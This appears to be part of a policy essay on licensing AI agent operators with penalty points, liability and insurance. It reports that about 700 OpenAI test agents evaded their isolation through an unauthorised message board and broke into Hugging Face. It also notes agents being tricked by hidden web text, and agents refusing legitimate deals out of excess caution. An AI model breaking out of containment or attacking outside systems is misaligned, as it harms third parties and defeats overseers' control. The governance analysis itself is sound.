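Some operators will cause more harm than they can pay for. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, explains that someone with 30,000 dollars will treat a liability of 100,000 dollars as if it were 30,000, because they can't lose more than they have. Such people take too little care and do too many risky things. Shavell's other example is a large company, an electric utility with assets of 100 million dollars that builds a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses. A large AI developer may likewise be unable to pay for a disaster.

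Suppose a small operator has 30,000 dollars, and its agents have a 5% chance each year of causing a loss of 100,000 dollars. Better supervision would cost 2,000 dollars a year and reduce the chance to 1%. This would prevent 4,000 dollars of expected losses a year, so it is worthwhile for society. But the operator can't lose more than the 30,000 dollars it has, so supervision saves it only 4% of that, or 1,200 dollars a year, and the operator won't pay for it.

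Suppose the operator would also lose a licence worth 60,000 dollars to it. Better supervision then saves it 4% of 90,000 dollars, or 3,600 dollars, and is worth buying. The threat of losing a licence can therefore deter an operator that has too little money for fines or damages to work.

Revoking a licence works only if the licence is hard to replace, as the chameleon carriers showed. It doesn't deter an operator that plans to disappear after one large fraud, and it doesn't pay the victim.

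### Whose licence would have lost points over Hugging Face?

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the outside AI evaluation organisation METR, found that about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from each other had used an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

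Hugging Face detected the break-in itself, but didn't know whose agents were responsible when it published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that a security alert on 19 July led the company to discover what its agents had been doing, and that it connected them to the break-in the next day. OpenAI came forward on 21 July. By then Hugging Face had reported the attack to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

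If each instance had held a licence, about 700 licences would have received points for one offence each. Many of the agents had stopped running on 12 July, four days before Hugging Face announced the attack, so suspending their licences would have achieved nothing. Points for the model version would have been almost as useless, because the model mainly responsible was an internal research model that OpenAI had never released, and OpenAI quarantined it after the incident.

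That leaves OpenAI, which had developed the model and was operating the agents. It was effectively the user too, since no customer had asked for the work. The case is good evidence that a company should hold the licence, but it can't show whether that company should be the developer or the operator.

The licence would also have to cover agents that aren't supposed to leave the laboratory. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents in this case off the internet, so it might never have applied for a licence to let them act there. The agents also used login credentials that some Hugging Face users had left exposed. A system that assigned points by credential would have penalised those users first.

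It isn't obvious how many points OpenAI should have received, but it would make more sense to count the attack as one very serious violation and review the licence immediately than to apply three points per agent or three points overall. Three points for each agent that joined in would total 2,100, although the agents were all part of one test. Three points for the whole attack would be the same penalty as for a single unwanted insurance policy.

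The review could also consider what OpenAI already knew. One of its teams had noticed activity on a message board and forbidden internet access in late May, but those who handled a related security problem in early July didn't realise how significant this was. A company that saw a warning sign and failed to pass it on should probably get more points than one that had no warning.

### Counting violations when an operator runs millions of tasks

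Suppose an operator's agents carry out two million tasks a month and commit one violation per 100,000 tasks, or 20 violations a month. If each violation adds three points and the limit is 12, the operator reaches the limit with its fourth violation, after about six days. The table compares this operator with two small ones.

| Operator | Tasks a month | Violations per 100,000 tasks | Violations a month | Average time to the fourth violation |
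|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large and careful | 2,000,000 | 1 | 20 | 6 days |
| Small and careless | 3,000 | 100 | 3 | 40 days |
| Small and careful | 3,000 | 1 | 0.03 | 11 years |

The careless operator is a hundred times as likely as the large one to commit a violation on any given task, yet it keeps its licence almost seven times as long. The small careful operator would never reach the limit in practice, because its points would expire first. If each instance had its own licence and did only one task, none could commit a second offence, however careless the operator was.

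A limit on the rate of violations solves this problem. If the authority allows five per 100,000 tasks, the large operator passes and the careless one fails. But a simple rate is unfair to small operators that have bad luck. The small careful operator has about a 3% chance of a violation in any month, and a single one would raise its rate for that month to 33 per 100,000. The authority could therefore apply the limit only to operators with at least four violations. The careless operator would still reach that number in about 40 days.

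An operator can lower its violation rate without becoming safer by adding harmless tasks. Suppose an operator has 20 violations in 200,000 tasks a month, or 10 per 100,000, which is twice the limit. If it has its agents check the date another 200,000 times, its rate falls to 5 per 100,000, which meets the limit. At a tenth of a cent per task, this costs 200 dollars. The operator could also split its existing tasks. If it counts finding, choosing, ordering and paying for a washing machine as four tasks instead of one, and splits its other work the same way, its rate falls by three quarters.

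The authority can make this harder by comparing violations only with similar activity. If all 20 violations were unauthorised payments and the agents made 50,000 payments in total, the rate is 40 per 100,000 payments, and checking the date more often doesn't lower it. The number of payments should come from banks or card networks, because operators, like trucking firms that report their own mileage, would have a reason to exaggerate it. An operator could still inflate the count by sending money back and forth between its own accounts, but it would pay transaction fees and might attract the bank's attention.

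A rate limit also doesn't cap total harm. The large operator in the example wrongs 240 people a year, and if its business doubles, it will wrong 480 without getting any closer to suspension. It should therefore pay a fine or compensation for each violation as well.

As with the three robotaxis on Route 101, it may be fairer to count violations with a common cause as one. If a faulty update leads to 20 wrong orders in an hour, the operator would still compensate all 20 customers. The authority could add more points if the same fault returns after the operator says it has fixed it. Somebody would have to investigate whether the violations had the same cause, so the counting can't be fully automatic.

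### Would operators stop reporting violations?

Penalty points give operators a reason to hide violations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which its models broke into outside systems during tests. If each case had carried three points, Anthropic would have reached a 12-point limit by disclosing them, while a company that hid the same four would have received none.

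Companies may hesitate to share information even without a licence at stake. METR acknowledges that it worried about discouraging AI companies from inviting outside investigators in future, and that this affected some decisions while it was drafting its report, though it stands by its conclusions. The Decoder reports that after the Hugging Face incident, METR called on AI companies to log such cases systematically and let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the investigations. A company might be less willing to do this if it could lose its licence over the findings.

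Aviation deals with this problem by protecting people who report their own mistakes. In the United States, a pilot who unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it within ten days to a programme run by NASA can avoid a fine or suspension. The protection doesn't cover crimes, accidents, or pilots with another recent violation on their record. A similar rule for AI operators probably wouldn't cover something as serious as a break-in at another company. But the message board that OpenAI's staff noticed in May would have been an ideal case, because a report might have led somebody to deal with it before the attack.

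Concealing a violation must then carry a higher expected penalty than reporting it. Suppose that outsiders would discover one violation in ten and that reporting a violation adds one point. An operator that only wants to minimise its expected points will report the violation if the penalty for being caught hiding it is at least 10 points. If reporting adds no points, a much smaller penalty for concealment is enough.

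When several companies know about a violation, the authority could also reward the first to report it, as competition authorities do with cartels. Idowu and colleagues mention the lorry maker MAN, which avoided a fine of about 1.2 billion euros by revealing a European price-fixing cartel. An operator and a developer that both knew about a dangerous fault would each have a reason to report it first.

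### Invented violations, provoked violations and appeals

A competitor could try to get an operator suspended by inventing violations. Besides confirming each violation before counting it, as France does with drivers' offences, the authority could penalise knowingly false complaints. Johnson's rules for AI agents that maintain a shared knowledge base let only agents with a good record dispute an entry, and limit how often anyone can dispute the same one. These restrictions wouldn't suit victims, who may have only one complaint and no record, but it would be reasonable to limit repeated complaints about the same event.

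Provoked violations are harder to handle because they really happened. A competitor could hide text on a web page that tricks a shopping agent into breaking a rule. It seems unfair to punish the operator for sabotage, but an agent that is easy to trick is dangerous to everyone who deals with it. The authority could give the operator a deadline to fix the weakness and add points only if the same trick works again afterwards. Whoever provoked the violation should also be penalised, if they can be identified.

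The authority will also make honest mistakes. Suppose a program checks the large operator's two million tasks and catches all 20 real violations, but also wrongly flags one in every 10,000 of the other tasks. That adds about 200 false alarms, so ten out of eleven flagged tasks will not be violations. If a person spends half an hour on each flagged task, the reviews will take 110 hours a month. An operator of this size can handle that workload, and human review is much better than letting the program issue points by itself.

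Operators also need a way to appeal to someone who didn't make the original decision. Appeals should be quick, because an operator that wins after three months may already have lost its customers. Ordinary points could take effect only after the appeal is over. If an agent seems dangerous, the authority could restrict it at once and hold a hearing within a few days.

If wrongful points are common, operators may make their agents too cautious. Idowu and colleagues warn that agents might refuse legitimate cooperation that would benefit everyone, such as two delivery firms sharing a van. The people who lose out are unlikely to complain, since they may never learn that the agent turned down a good deal.

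### Operators too important to suspend

An authority will hesitate to suspend an operator that a hospital or a city's deliveries depend on, even if that operator is far over the points limit. The same problem arises with the largest certificate issuers.

Threats of smaller sanctions are more believable. Idowu and colleagues suggest limiting an agent to low-value deals or certain partners before excluding it for a fixed time, and barring it permanently only after repeated or severe violations. The scheme in *Law at the Speed of AI* would also allow an agent's permissions to be narrowed instead of revoked where stopping the agent would cause serious losses. An authority could stop an operator from taking on new customers, much as Chrome rejected only new Entrust certificates. Existing customers would keep their service, but the operator would lose business to competitors until it fixed the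 problem.

These sanctions wouldn't be enough for an operator whose agents were causing serious harm. To make a shutdown possible, the law could require hospitals and other essential services to have a second supplier ready and to practise moving to it. This would cost money, but they need a backup anyway in case their supplier goes bankrupt or has a long outage.

### Who controls the power to revoke

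A system that can disable a dangerous agent within seconds can also disable a political opponent's agent. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) raises a similar concern about digital driving licences in the United States. People whose plastic licence is cancelled can usually still use the card to prove their age, but a state could deactivate a digital licence remotely. If shops, banks and websites all required a digital licence, losing it would shut its owner out of much of ordinary life.

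This could happen because of an error, a false accusation or political abuse. The ACLU's example of abuse is the Trump administration's decision to move 6,000 immigrants with valid Social Security numbers into the "dead file", which cut off their ability to work, receive benefits and use banks.

The ACLU wants states to make it technically impossible for an issuer to disable somebody's digital identity remotely. Applying the same requirement to agents would rule out a revocable licence. But the ACLU also argues that someone who loses the right to drive should still be able to prove their name and age. An agent licence could follow this principle if suspending it stopped the agent from acting but left the owner able to log in, shop and deal with the tax office themselves. That protection would become less useful if many services stopped dealing with people directly.

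The law could also limit the grounds for revocation and guarantee a hearing, as the ACLU recommends for digital identity. It could require licences only for businesses and for private agents that handle large sums, so most people could use a personal assistant without one. Some careless private users would go unpunished, but they would be able to do less harm.

The danger would remain if a large platform controlled revocation instead of the state. The platform might exclude a competitor's agents, and customers may have fewer rights against it than against a public authority. *Law at the Speed of AI* argues that companies building agents shouldn't run the register, because nobody should judge their own case. Having several independent issuers would limit each one's power, but they would have to share records of serious violations, and a court should be able to overrule them.

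### What a licence adds to liability, insurance and limits on actions

Liability has a large advantage over a licence because the victim gets the money, and nobody has to set a points scale. But it fails when the operator is too poor to pay damages, as in Shavell's example, or when each loss is too small to be worth a lawsuit. Few people would sue over an unwanted insurance policy at 15 euros a month, even if an agent had sold it to 100,000 others. A licensing authority could add up those complaints and suspend the operator.

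Compulsory insurance makes sure there is money for the victim and makes the operator consider more of the risk before starting an activity. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, gives the example of a person with 100,000 dollars who has a 1% chance of causing a million dollars of harm. Without insurance, they expect to pay 1,000 dollars. If the law requires 500,000 dollars of cover, the premium is 5,000 dollars, and they may decide that the activity isn't worth it.

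Whether insurance makes operators more careful depends on what the insurer can observe. If the insurer can see that an operator supervises its agents well, it can charge a lower premium. If it can't, the operator pays the same premium either way and has less reason to take care than it would without insurance, because the insurer covers the loss. The table applies this to the small operator from earlier, for whom better supervision costs 2,000 dollars a year. It assumes that insurance covers the whole loss at a fair price and that an operator that causes a loss would lose its licence, worth 60,000 dollars.

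| Arrangement | Operator's yearly saving from better supervision | Worth the $2,000? |
|---|---|---|
| Liability only | $1,200 | No |
| Liability and a licence | $3,600 | Yes |
| Insurance, insurer can observe care | $4,000 | Yes |
| Insurance, insurer cannot observe care | $0 | No |
| Insurance, insurer cannot observe care, and a licence | $2,400 | Yes |

Insurance alone works best when insurers can observe how much care the insured party takes, so a licence is most useful when they can't. A reliable record of violations would also help insurers set premiums, as drivers' points already do in some countries, and the licensing authority could refuse a licence to anyone without insurance.

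Compulsory insurance can exclude operators who ought to be allowed to take part. A new company may expect to do far more good than harm but be unable to pay the premium until it has customers. The government could instead require operators to have a minimum amount of money. Shavell shows that this can be better than insurance when insurers can't observe how careful operators are, because operators keep their own money at risk. But it also keeps out some worthwhile businesses, so the best minimum is lower than the full harm an operator might cause. A deposit like the one discussed for open registers works similarly, except that the operator hands over the money in advance.

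Limits on what an agent can do are better than any of these at preventing foreseen harm. A payment limit works even if the operator is bankrupt. But an agent can do harm without breaking any limit, as with the unwanted insurance policy. *Law at the Speed of AI* discusses an example from Kolt in which an agent runs a profitable online business by dubious means. A spending ceiling and a list of approved trading partners wouldn't stop that agent from misleading customers about prices.

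Penalty points could cover such cases and also determine how strict the limits are. An operator with a clean record might let its agents spend up to 500 euros without asking. At 6 points it would have to lower the limit to 100 euros, and at 9 it would need a person's approval for every purchase. This would reduce the damage its agents could do well before it reached 12 points, and customers would have some warning before they lost the service.
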